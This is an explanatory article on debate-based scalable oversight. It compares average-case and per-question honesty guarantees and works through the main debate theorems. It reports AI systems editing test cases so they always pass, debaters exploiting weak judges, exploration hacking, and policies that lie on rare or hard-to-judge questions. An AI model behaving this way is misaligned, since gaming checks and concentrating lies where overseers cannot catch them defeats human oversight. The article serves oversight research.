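# Average-case and per-question honesty guarantees in oversight training

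## What is an oversight game, and when does a policy count as honest?

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Some proposals use an oversight game, a training setup with rules meant to reward AI systems most for honest answers. In debate, for example, one AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge or scoring rule sets the reward.

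Oversight training rewards a system over a large collection of questions, so a high score is evidence about its answers taken together. Researchers therefore distinguish average-case honesty, which limits how often the system answers falsely across the whole collection, from per-question honesty, which limits how often it does so on each question. A system can meet the average-case standard and still give a false answer every time it is asked a particular question.

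### Why judges need help

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a human supervisor can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They cannot perform others but can still judge the result, as when a robot does a backflip. In the hardest cases, the behaviour is too complicated for a person to understand without help, or the answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. Human approval is then a poor training signal, because an answer with a hidden flaw earns the same reward as a sound one.

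*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent's finished paper depends on many small decisions, each with several plausible options, and on unwritten requirements, such as not calculating hundreds of subgroup statistics and then picking the most surprising one to analyse. Even an expert would find it very difficult to judge the full output directly. Mistakes in supervision can also do harm. Li and colleagues point out that AI systems often cheat in slightly misconfigured software-engineering environments, for instance by editing the test cases so that they always pass.

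### One debate, from question to reward

Irving and colleagues proposed adding a second AI with an incentive to expose the flaws. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with code review. An AI system has produced a large pull request (a set of proposed code changes), and the question is whether the code is correct. The coding debater says it is. The reviewing debater replies that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coding debater traces the function step by step on that input and argues that the value is right. The reviewing debater then disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library function, saying that the library does not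 behave as claimed. The coding debater cites the library's documentation, and the reviewing debater answers that the production environment runs a version that differs from that documentation. A human judge can then settle the dispute quickly by checking the production version, without having read or understood the pull request.

The judge's finding then becomes a reward. In the formal game of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the training process draws a question x and the defending debater commits to a yes-or-no answer, written A(x). The two debaters exchange messages. A verification procedure, which can consult human judgement, converts the messages into a number between −1 and 1. The defender receives that number and the attacker receives its negative, so whatever one gains the other loses. (In prover-estimator debate itself the attacker assigns probabilities to the defender's subclaims and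 does not choose which one to contest.)

A debate like this covers one line of argument out of a very large tree of possible arguments and replies. Irving and colleagues compare it to the board game Go, where a single game between strong players is evidence about the best opening move even though nobody has played out the alternatives. The comparison depends on the strength of the players, because the faulty code is still rewarded if the reviewing debater overlooks the library version. They also note that the debate can stop once training is over. The system then answers without a debate, and users rely on whatever it learned in training.

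Debate helps judges more in some settings than in others. In the first experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes later results as mixed. Debate has helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but without such an advantage it has not consistently beaten having the judge answer directly. Debate training with a weaker AI judge has raised accuracy in mathematical reasoning, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. These findings all concern debate before a judge, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes from methods, also called "debate", in which several AI models discuss a problem and take a majority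 vote.

### Policies, payoffs and equilibria

A policy is the trained system seen as a rule that gives an answer, or probabilities over answers, for every question. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a weather reporter that takes in a weather report and a question such as "What is the temperature?" Its policy specifies the answer for each combination of report and question, including combinations that never came up in training.

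The question distribution μ assigns each question the probability that training draws it, and the mass of a set of questions is its total probability. If one training question in fifty concerns database code, database questions have mass 0.02. A policy's expected payoff is its average payoff over questions drawn from μ. A coding debater that receives +1 on 90% of draws and −1 on the other 10% has an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

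Two policies are in equilibrium when neither debater could raise its expected payoff by switching to another policy. For instance, if the coding debater submits only sound code and the reviewing debater contests whatever looks weakest, their policies are in equilibrium when neither could expect a higher payoff by coding or reviewing differently. Real training will probably stop somewhat short of equilibrium, and the training shortfall α measures by how much. If the coding debater's expected payoff is 0.80 and the best policy available to it would raise that to 0.83, its shortfall is 0.03. In an α-approximate equilibrium, each debater's shortfall is at most α.

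Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the defender commits to a policy and the attacker then responds to it. In the approximate form, the attacker's response must come within α of the best one, whatever policy the defender has chosen. The defender's policy must come within α of the best it could do, given how the attacker would respond to each alternative.

Equilibrium here applies to whole policies. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) state this explicitly in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, which outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. One set of model weights determines how a debater behaves in all debates, and in equilibrium no other policy would improve the debater's expected payoff. The condition therefore applies to an average over μ and does not require that each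 individual debate went as well as it could have.

### Honesty as belief and honesty as correctness

In the everyday sense, people are honest if they say what they believe, even when they are wrong. *Truthful AI* (2021) applies this idea to machines, defining an AI system as honest if it only makes statements it believes, and truthful if all or almost all of its statements are true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, compares a model's statements with its beliefs and separately compares its beliefs with the facts.

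Friedl and colleagues define an answer as truthful if it states the real value of the thing asked about, and as honest if it states the value the system considers most probable given what it has observed. Suppose the wind gauge behind the weather report has jammed at zero and the system cannot know this. "No wind" may then be its best guess, which makes the answer honest, but on a windy day it is false. The two standards can therefore differ, but Friedl and colleagues prove that they coincide in suitable environments for a system that is capable enough and well enough placed to guess correctly.

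A definition of honesty based on belief is hard to apply when nobody can read the model's beliefs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) observes that researchers can sometimes determine from a model's internal workings what it assesses to be true, but that honesty is "operationally undefined" when they cannot.

The debate theorems avoid the difficulty by defining honesty as correctness. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work, every question x has a correct answer L(x), equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the defender is dishonest on x when A(x) ≠ L(x). Buhl and colleagues likewise define honesty as "outputting correct answers". The definitions below also use "honest" to mean correct.

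Oddly, this usage counts a sincere mistake as dishonest and a true statement as honest even if the system took it to be false. Treating mistakes as dishonesty would be harsh on a system that had no way of knowing better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues soften this by assuming that, on nearly all questions drawn from μ, a single policy within the debaters' reach answers both the question and every subquestion correctly. Training could then have corrected a wrong answer to any of those questions.

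L(x) depends on proofs that someone can verify by consulting human judgement, so if people are systematically mistaken about some kind of question, the answer that counts as correct can be wrong too. Buhl and colleagues therefore treat the reliability of human input as a claim that needs its own evidence, and they expect it to be among the hardest parts of the argument to support.

### Error on average and error on each question

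With honesty understood in this way, the basic quantity is the per-question error:

e(x) = Pr[A(x) ≠ L(x)]

The quantity e(x) is the probability that the policy answers question x falsely. The question is fixed, so the only randomness is the policy's own, such as the random sampling a language model uses to produce text. If the policy always gives the same answer to the same question, e(x) is either 0 or 1.

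Average-case honesty with bound ε means that

Σ μ(x) · e(x) ≤ ε, summed over all questions x.

In words, if μ supplies the question, the chance of a false answer is at most ε. Per-question honesty with bound δ on a stated set S of questions means that

e(x) ≤ δ for every x in S.

For every question in S, the chance of a false answer is at most δ. This second condition does not depend on the distribution μ.

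Guarantees in machine learning usually hold on average. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) explains that the standard theoretical guarantee for a trained predictor covers only its expected loss, so the predictor can be far from the truth in low-probability regions and still show high accuracy on test data. Similarly, *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (2022) notes that a model that performs well on average may not perform well on a single query. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe their results as average-case and define success for a debate protocol as correct answers to "almost all questions" in every equilibrium.

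Average-case honesty requires that, with high probability over both the draw of the question and the policy's randomness, the answer is correct. Per-question honesty requires that, for every question in S, with high probability, the answer is correct. Swapping "for every question" and "with high probability" gives a still stronger requirement, that with high probability the answers to all the questions in S are correct at once. For example, suppose S contains 1,000 questions and a policy errs on each with probability 1%, independently of the others. The policy satisfies per-question honesty with δ = 0.01, but the chance that it answers all 1,000 correctly is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000.

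Per-question honesty on all the questions that μ can supply implies average-case honesty with the same bound, since an average cannot exceed its largest value. An average-case bound implies much less about individual questions. Each term μ(x)e(x) in the average is at most ε, so e(x) ≤ ε/μ(x). With 10,000 equally likely questions and ε = 0.01, this gives e(x) ≤ 100, which doesn't constrain e(x) on any individual question because a probability never exceeds 1.

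### Two policies with the same average

Two policies can have the same average error of 1% on those 10,000 questions. The spread policy errs with probability 1% on every question, while the concentrated policy always errs on a fixed set of 100 questions and never on the other 9,900.

| | Spread policy | Concentrated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average error over μ | 1% | 1% |
| Error on a question in the fixed set | 1% | 100% |
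| Error on any other question | 1% | 0% |
| Smallest δ that holds for every question | 0.01 | 1 |
| Error on a question in the fixed set, by majority of five independent answers | about 0.001% | 100% |

Both policies satisfy average-case honesty with ε = 0.01. Only the spread policy offers any protection on each question, and asking repeatedly increases that protection. A majority of five independent answers is wrong about one time in 100,000. Asking the concentrated policy again produces the same false answer. The concentrated policy satisfies per-question honesty, even with δ = 0, on the 9,900 questions outside the fixed set, but this helps only someone who knows which questions those are.

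In the code-review example, suppose the 100 questions are all the pull requests that touch a company's payment library. The engineers who maintain that library get a wrong verdict every time, while the error rate across the company is 1%. An ordinary random sample would not distinguish the two policies either, because each fresh draw from μ produces a false answer with probability 1% under both, so the number of errors in the sample follows the same distribution. The payoff in debate training is also an average over μ, so nearly optimal training can leave the concentrated policy in place.

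## How can a nearly optimal policy still lie on some questions?

The training payoff is an average over μ, so a false answer to a rare question lowers it very little. How many questions a nearly optimal policy can answer falsely depends on the training shortfall α and on how much each false answer lowers the payoff.

### What a false answer costs

The payoff gap g(x) is the payoff a policy loses by answering question x falsely instead of honestly. Suppose the coding debater's expected payoff on a pull request is 0.9 for the correct verdict and 0.8 for the wrong one. The gap is then 0.1. If the reviewing debater found flaws more often, a false verdict would win less often and the gap would be wider.

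Expected payoff is a sum over questions in which μ(x) weights the payoff on each question x. Take a policy that answers every question honestly, and change its answers to false ones on a set S. The terms outside S stay as they were, and each term inside S falls by μ(x)g(x). The policy therefore loses

Σ μ(x) · g(x), summed over the questions in S.

If a policy answers x falsely only some of the time, its loss on x is μ(x)g(x) multiplied by the per-question error e(x). A policy with a shortfall of at most α cannot earn more than α less than the honest policy, because the honest policy is one of the alternatives it could switch to. Hence

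Σ μ(x) · e(x) · g(x) ≤ α, summed over all questions x.

Now suppose the gap is at least g on every question. Putting g in place of each g(x) cannot make the sum larger, so dividing by g gives

Σ μ(x) · e(x) ≤ α/g.

The left side is the average error, so the policy satisfies average-case honesty with ε = α/g. If it always lies on S and never lies elsewhere, the mass of S is at most α/g. When the gap is exactly g throughout S, a policy can reach this limit, because it can lie on any set of mass α/g and stay within its shortfall. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly compare the trained defender's payoff with an honest defender's in their equilibrium proof.

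Gaps usually differ between questions, and a policy can lie on more questions for the same loss in expected payoff when their gaps are small. If 5% of questions have a gap of only 0.02, a policy that lies on all of them loses 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 in expected payoff. With a gap of 0.1, lying on just 1% of questions would lose the same amount.

### The limit for a single question

If no gap is negative, each term in the sum is at most α, so for each question

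e(x) ≤ α/(μ(x)g(x)).

This inequality restricts e(x) only if μ(x) is greater than α/g(x). With α = 0.001 and a gap g(x) of 0.1, it restricts e(x) only for questions that make up more than 1% of training draws.

| Share of training draws | Upper limit on e(x) | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | False at most 10% of the time |
| 2% | 0.5 | False at most half the time |
| 1% | 1 | None |
| 0.01% | 100 | None |
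| 1 in 10 million | 100,000 | None |

At most 99 questions can each make up more than 1% of the draws, so in a training set of any realistic size, nearly all questions fall below that threshold.

Suppose training draws from 10 million equally likely questions, again with α = 0.001 and a gap of 0.1 on each. The policy may lie on up to 0.001/0.1 = 1% of them, or 100,000 questions. Any of the 10 million could be among those 100,000, so the inequality doesn't guarantee honesty on any particular question. A lie on one question lowers the expected payoff by only 0.0000001 × 0.1 = 0.00000001, so the inequality constrains each question only if α is below 0.00000001. Holding the error on each question to 1% would require an α 100 times smaller still.

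Better debate rules can widen the gap, but never beyond 2, because payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Even with a gap of 2 on every question, a shortfall of 0.001 would allow lies on 5,000 of the 10 million questions.

A developer would also struggle to confirm that the shortfall was small enough. If payoffs have a standard deviation of about 1 across debates, the noise in an average over n independent debates is about 1/√n, so reducing it to 0.00000001 would take around 10 quadrillion debates. Buhl and colleagues propose diminishing returns from further training as one sign of convergence. But they also warn of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. Payoffs could then level off well below the best available.

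*Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) studies a stricter standard, which requires each player's action to come within a small margin of the best response after every possible history of the game, judged at the moment of choice. Radner's earlier, weaker standard judges players by their expected payoff before play begins. If the draw of a question counts as part of the history, a policy that met the stricter standard with margin α would lose at most α on each question once training had drawn it. Then e(x) ≤ α/g(x), without μ(x) in the denominator, and the same α = 0.001 and gap of 0.1 would limit the error on every question to 1%. But debate training rewards the average over draws, so nearly optimal training achieves only the weaker standard.

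### How the opponent affects the gap

Some debate protocols guarantee a positive gap on every question they cover. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most papers in a field support it. The defender lists two-thirds of the papers as supporting it. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the listed papers do not support it, so an attacker that picks one at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false subclaim. The debate then continues on that subclaim in the same way.

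Over five such rounds, the chance of catching a lie is at least (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. An honest defender always wins, so with payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, honesty beats lying by at least about 0.002 in expected payoff on every question. If the gap is no larger than this, a policy whose average payoff is 0.001 below the optimum can still lie on about half the questions. Repeating the debate widens the gap. If the attacker needs to expose the lie only once in 3,000 debates on the same question, it succeeds about 95% of the time.

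On other questions the gap may be close to zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a defender who claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The defender splits the range of possible factors into intervals and claims none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but neither can find the factors, so the attacker doesn't know which interval to contest. In an ordinary recursive debate, where the attacker must choose one, the false answer will almost always win. Prover-estimator debate is meant to avoid this problem.

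An attacker may also fail to expose lies that it could have exposed. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round. The defender gives an answer and one of two arguments, only one of which is sound. If the defender uses the sound argument, the judge returns the correct answer whatever the attacker replies, but if it uses the unsound one, the judge adopts the attacker's reply. The defender does not know which argument is sound, so it picks an answer and an argument at random and keeps them until it loses.

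The defender has a one in four chance of starting with the false answer and the unsound argument. If it does, and the attacker always agrees with it, it never loses and so never changes. With such an attacker, the defender answers falsely in at least a quarter of all rounds on average, even though its expected number of losses over all of training is at most 1.5. If the attacker always disagrees, the expected number of false answers is at most 1.5. The defender's payoff alone is therefore poor evidence of honesty.

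Lechner and colleagues also prove that the number of false answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets, where a debater's regret is the number of losses it could have avoided. If the defender answers correctly with arguments that nobody can refute, the round has no false answer. In every other round, one debater loses, and that loss counts towards its regret.

The calculation with α needs a similar correction. If the attacker may also fall α short of its best response, its missed challenges can reduce what the defender loses by lying by up to α. The limit on the mass of lies then rises from α/g to 2α/g, or from 100,000 questions to 200,000 in the example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof also counts α twice, once for each debater. An attacker this close to its best response can still leave a particular small set of questions entirely uncontested, because ignoring them lowers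 its average payoff as little as lying on them lowers the defender's.

### Exact optimality and limited capacity

If both debaters play exactly optimally, the shortfall is zero and the sum of μ(x)e(x)g(x) must also be zero. If no gap is negative, every term must then be zero, so e(x) = 0 on every question with positive mass and a positive gap. (When μ covers a continuum of questions, there can be exceptions with a total mass of zero.) In the example, an exactly optimal policy would answer all 10 million questions honestly.

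This conclusion does not hold for questions where honesty earns no more reward than lying. If the judge cannot tell the false answer from the honest one, g(x) is zero and an optimal policy may give either. If the judge systematically favors the false answer, g(x) is negative and an optimal policy lies.

The argument also assumes an unrestricted policy class, in which the answer to one question can change without affecting any others. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition, the available policies might be all language models of a given architecture and size. Such networks don't meet the assumption, because a network of fixed size cannot store a separate answer to every possible question, and changing its weights to correct one answer may make others worse.

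Suppose a simple rule gives the right answer to all but 300,000 of the 10 million questions, and the network can learn only 200,000 of the exceptions. The best available policy learns the exceptions with the highest values of μ(x)g(x) and gets the remaining 100,000 wrong. Its shortfall is zero because no policy in its class scores higher. The limit α/g does not apply, since it comes from comparing a policy with the fully honest one, which this network cannot represent.

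A weaker limit holds if the best available policy is honest on all but a small mass γ of questions. Suppose for simplicity that every gap equals g and the attacker always plays its best response. The best available policy then earns at most γg less than a fully honest one, and the trained policy earns at most α less than the best available one. The mass of lies is therefore at most γ + α/g. With γ = 0.001, the limit in the example rises from 100,000 questions to 110,000. The trained policy may lie on questions that the best available policy answers honestly, so knowing which questions are too hard for the best available policy is not enough to predict where the trained one will fail.

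### Questions that training never draws

If μ(x) = 0, the policy's answer to x does not affect its expected payoff, so even an exactly optimal policy can give any answer to x. This matters if the question distribution changes after training.

Training uses a finite number of draws, so a question with positive mass may also never come up. The chance that a question of mass 1/n is absent from n independent draws is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 37% when n is large. With 10 million equally likely questions and 10 million draws, around 3.7 million questions never appear. It would take about 160 million draws for the expected number of missing questions to fall below one.

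If the policy class is unrestricted, a policy could be honest on every question in the sample and lie on all 3.7 million others. It would get the best possible payoff on the sample, but its shortfall over μ would be about 0.37 × 0.1 = 0.037, 37 times the value assumed in the example. So a high payoff in training shows that α is small only if something connects the policy's answers on unseen questions to its answers on the sample.

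Training on a question once may not help much either. If the attacker catches a lie in one debate out of 1,024, a policy that lies on the same question in ten debates has less than a 1% chance of losing any of them. Training will almost certainly have rewarded those lies exactly as it would have rewarded honest answers.

### Does generalisation rule out isolated lies?

The calculations so far show which policies a given shortfall permits, but one objection is that training is unlikely to produce most of them. A neural network uses the same weights to answer every question, so a correction on one database question tends to change its answers to others. To lie on 100,000 questions scattered at random among 10 million, the network would have to memorise the exceptions, and the training reward does not encourage that. The same generalisation could also keep answers honest on questions that training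 never sampled.

Similarly, if a theorem limited the error rate, Buhl and colleagues would put significant weight on the system being aligned more broadly, or at least not egregiously misaligned. They also think it plausible that human judges make fewer mistakes where the consequences are more severe, which would leave only inconsequential errors. They say they are far from confident in this approach.

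Research on emergent misalignment gives some indirect evidence of how much training on a few questions affects behaviour on others. Researchers fine-tune a model (train it further) on a narrow set of examples and find that it misbehaves on unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting misalignment as broad but uneven across evaluation questions. The breadth supports the objection, but the unevenness means that training can change behaviour on some questions much less than on others.

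The spread can also depend on superficial features of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but differences in response length largely explained this. After the researchers evened out the lengths while preserving the meaning, they could again push the models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Honest behaviour might likewise carry over from one set of questions to another for reasons that have little to do with honesty.

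Generalisation can spread dishonesty too. Li and colleagues note that some AI systems that learned to cheat in software-engineering environments later behaved dishonestly and harmfully in settings unrelated to coding. Lechner and colleagues prove a related result about how mistaken verdicts affect debaters that cooperate to learn the correct answers. For any number d above 1, they construct a learning problem in which the best deterministic strategy makes at most d mistakes if every verdict is accurate. If k verdicts are wrong, every strategy can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to k times d.

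Because a network treats similar questions similarly, it can also learn some concentrated lies more easily. If 100,000 exceptions all concern the payment library, the network can learn one simple rule instead of memorising each exception. The questions on which judges miss errors may have something in common too, such as a technique that few reviewers understand. Buhl and colleagues' main concern about the errors that remain after training is that a system might produce harmful outputs specifically where human judgement cannot catch them.

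To turn the objection into a guarantee, a developer would need to limit how much the policy's honesty can vary between questions. Suppose a group of questions has total mass m, and the errors on any two of them differ by at most λ. Lies within the group can put the policy at most α below optimal, so the group's average error is at most α/(mg), and the error on each question is at most α/(mg) + λ. For a group that makes up 10% of training, with α = 0.001, g = 0.1 and λ = 0.02, the error on every question is at most 12%, including any question that training never drew.

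The developer would have to define the group without knowing where the errors are, and show that λ holds for every question in it, including rare and oddly worded ones. Similar behaviour on most of the group would not be enough, and a measured error rate would not be enough either, because a few isolated lies barely affect it.

One route would be a proof that training cannot produce a policy that singles out a small part of the group. Another would be a method that reliably finds the circumstances in which a model would answer differently. Buhl and colleagues hope that interpretability research, which studies models' internal workings, might provide such a method, but they do not claim to have one. Zhang and colleagues took a small step in this direction by using a model's internal activations, recorded before fine-tuning, to predict its alignment scores on particular questions afterwards.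 A guarantee would also require a limit on how wrong these predictions could be for any single question.

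## What do the debate theorems guarantee about a single question?

The main debate theorems guarantee different things about a single question. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that optimal play leads to the right answer on every question in a very large class. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that an honest debater with limited computing power can win on every question in a smaller class. Of the three theorems, only the one about prover-estimator debate, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, describes trained policies, and it limits only the share of questions that a policy answers falsely.

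| Theorem | Questions covered | Source of any remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal play (2018) | Every question in the class | None, if both debaters play optimally |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Every question in the class | Random choices within the debate |
| Prover-estimator debate (corrected 2026) | All but a small share of questions drawn from μ | Which question training draws |

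### Optimal play

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm and give the debaters unlimited computing power. Their theorem covers PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the question, however long it takes. For any such problem, they show how to choose a judge so that optimal play gives the correct answer on every input.

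Counting prime numbers is one example. Suppose a debater claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. The debater must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The two numbers have to add up to 169, so at least one of them is wrong. The opponent points to a wrong half, the debater splits that half in the same way, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition and test whether that number is prime. An opponent that can always tell which half is wrong will defeat every false count, so the theorem does not depend on the question distribution μ.

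Irving and colleagues acknowledge that no practical system will play optimally. They hope that debaters that play close to optimally would still try to be honest, sometimes missing arguments but not deliberately misleading the judge. They call this "far from a solid argument" and suggest that a model with randomness would let researchers analyse approximately optimal play.

The theorem also depends on choosing a judge to suit the problem. With a weaker judge, honesty can lose on particular questions even when both sides play well. In the digit experiment described earlier, a search algorithm chose the moves for both debaters, and the dishonest one still won on some images. The successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, and the judge was particularly easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because the debaters could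 reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest one could not point to a blank area where an 8 would have a stroke.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In practice, a dishonest debater may be able to quickly write an argument whose flaw would take an honest opponent exponentially long to find. Giving both debaters unlimited computing power hides this problem. Doubly-efficient debate avoids it by making the defender write out the whole argument. The honest debaters then need only a moderate amount of computation, and the judge needs far less.

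In the simplest version, the defender writes down every step of its reasoning, the attacker names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A defender with a correct answer can write an argument with no wrong steps and win whichever step the attacker names. If the answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest attacker can find it by doing the computation itself.

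The formal definition has two conditions, for a defender who always argues that the answer is yes:

- **Completeness:** for every question whose correct answer is yes, an honest defender wins with probability at least c against every possible attacker.
- **Soundness:** for every question whose correct answer is no, every possible defender wins with probability at most s against an honest attacker.

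Both conditions must hold for every question, even when the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same query, c is 1 and s is 0, so the honest side always wins.

Human judgement is not fully consistent, so the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues also covers judges whose answers vary at random. In its example, an AI system reviews the literature on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The defender leaves out a study because of a clear methodological flaw and estimates that 75% of human raters would agree about the flaw. If the attacker disputes the estimate, raters examine the study, and the defender wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

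For judges of this kind, the theorem gives c = 3/5 and s = 2/5. The remaining chance of a wrong verdict comes from random choices within the debate, so repetition reduces it on every question, whereas repetition did not reduce the errors of the concentrated policy described earlier. If the honest side plays well in each of about 135 debates on the same question, the majority verdict is wrong only about 1% of the time.

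The theorem requires that small changes in the raters' probabilities cannot add up to a large change in the final answer. Under this condition, the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the reasoning. However, with the published protocol's constants, settling one disputed step still takes around 20 million judgements, even if the final answer shifts no more than the raters' probabilities do.

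Here too, the correct answer depends on human judgement, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to judges who are wrong about even a limited number of queries. Writing everything out is also a lot of work. For a pull request, the coding debater would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

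### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

Recursive debate is less demanding, because the debaters examine only one subclaim at a time. But a dishonest debater can break a false claim into subclaims so that neither side can tell which one is false, as in the prime-number example in the previous section. In prover-estimator debate, the defender (the prover) still breaks claims into subclaims, but the attacker (the estimator) only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then chooses which one to pursue.

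*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes an earlier version of the protocol. The main theorem in the original preprint had an error caused by its definition of stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

In the corrected version, an argument is ρ-stable if small errors about its subclaims have a limited effect on its conclusion. For instance, if each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion of a 4-stable argument has at most a 4% chance of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. The majority is overturned only if at least one-sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, are reversed. If someone picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being reversed and the conclusion is certain to change, so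 ρ = 4.

The protocol also fixes d, the number of times the prover breaks down a claim. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a debate about a pull request would go like this:

1. The prover answers yes or no to the question "Is this code correct?"
2. The estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or no at random with that probability, and the prover receives 1/ρ^(d+1), or 1/256, if the draw matches its answer.
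3. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into subclaims, perhaps one for each module.
4. The estimator assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of answers to the subclaims. The protocol draws one combination and works out what it implies about the original claim. The prover gains if the new probabilities disagree with the old estimate in the direction it named, and loses if they disagree in the other direction.
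5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 3 and 4 repeat for that subclaim until the prover has broken down three claims.
6. The prover says whether the estimate for the last subclaim is too high or too low, and a human judge decides whether that subclaim is true. The prover gains or loses the difference between the judge's answer and the estimate.

The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each time. The three comparisons in step 4 have weights of 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the human judgement has a weight of 1. Suppose the estimator gives a 90% probability that the login module works, but its probabilities for the functions inside that module imply only 60%. If the prover has said that 90% was too high, it gains 0.3 × 1/16, or about 0.02, on average. The game is zero-sum, so the estimator loses the same amount.

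### What honest and dishonest provers earn

Theorem 6.1 of the corrected paper describes how much a prover can earn by being honest and by lying. Its completeness part requires that a single policy within the prover's reach answer the question and all its subclaims correctly, and that the breakdown this policy produces be ρ-stable at every point the debate might reach. If each condition fails on at most a share β of questions drawn from μ, then on at least a share 1 − 2β of them an honest prover's expected earnings are at least 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/256 in the example.

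This guarantee holds separately for each question that meets the conditions, and against an estimator of any size. An estimator that starts with a completely wrong estimate denies the prover the initial 1/256, but the next comparison puts 1/64 at risk. If the estimator tries to hide the error by spreading it among the subclaims, stability means that at least one subclaim must carry an error at least a quarter as large. The prover's reward for exposing an error there is four times as large, so the estimator cannot escape the loss by delaying it.

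Soundness is weaker. For every prover policy, there is an estimator with somewhat more computing power that keeps the prover's average payoff over μ to at most

(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small allowance for imperfect estimates. This part does not require stable arguments, so unstable ones cannot give a dishonest prover a higher average payoff. It sets no limit, however, on what a lie can earn on an individual question.

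A shorter debate, with d = 1 and ρ = 4, shows how much this matters. The debate is about pull requests with ten modules each. A failing test shows that exactly one module contains a bug, but neither debater can tell which. The prover falsely claims that the code is correct. The estimator gives that claim a probability of zero and gives each module a 90% chance of being free of bugs. The prover picks a module and says that 90% is too low, and the judge inspects that module.

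The prover gains 0.1 if the module has no bug and loses 0.9 if it has the bug. It picks a bug-free module nine times in ten, so its average payoff is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. An honest answer would earn 1/16, or about 0.06, if the conditions for completeness hold. Training over many such pull requests therefore favours honesty, even though the lie earns more than an honest answer would on nine out of ten of them.

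The payoff gap is negative on most of these questions but positive on average. The previous section's limits on individual questions assume that no gap is negative, so they do not apply here. Running more debates about the same pull request may not help either, because a prover that always picks the same sound module will gain every time.

### From payoffs to a limit on false answers

Theorem 6.2 uses these payoffs to limit the share of false answers in equilibrium. Write u(A, B) for the prover's average payoff over μ when the prover uses policy A and the estimator uses policy B. The estimator's average payoff is −u(A, B). In an α-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader, the prover commits to a policy A*, and the estimator has a response B*(A) to every policy A that the prover might choose. These satisfy

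u(A, B*(A)) ≤ u(A, B) + α for every A and B, and

u(A*, B*(A*)) ≥ u(A, B*(A)) − α for every A.

The upper line limits the estimator's shortfall and the lower line limits the prover's. The prover has to commit to a policy first because the proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly playing that policy against itself.

Suppose that each of the two completeness conditions fails on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, that α is below ε/ρ^(d+1), and that the estimator is large enough to achieve η = ε/ρ^(d+1). Then in every such equilibrium, the prover correctly answers a question drawn from μ with probability above 1 − 5ε.

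For the proof, let γ now be the share of questions that the trained prover answers falsely. By soundness, some estimator would keep this prover's payoff to at most (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η. The trained estimator may do worse than that by up to α, so the prover earns at most

(1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η + α.

By completeness, an honest prover would earn at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator's response. The trained prover can fall short of this by at most α. Combining the two limits and multiplying by ρ^(d+1) gives

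γ ≤ 2ε + ηρ^(d+1) + 2αρ^(d+1).

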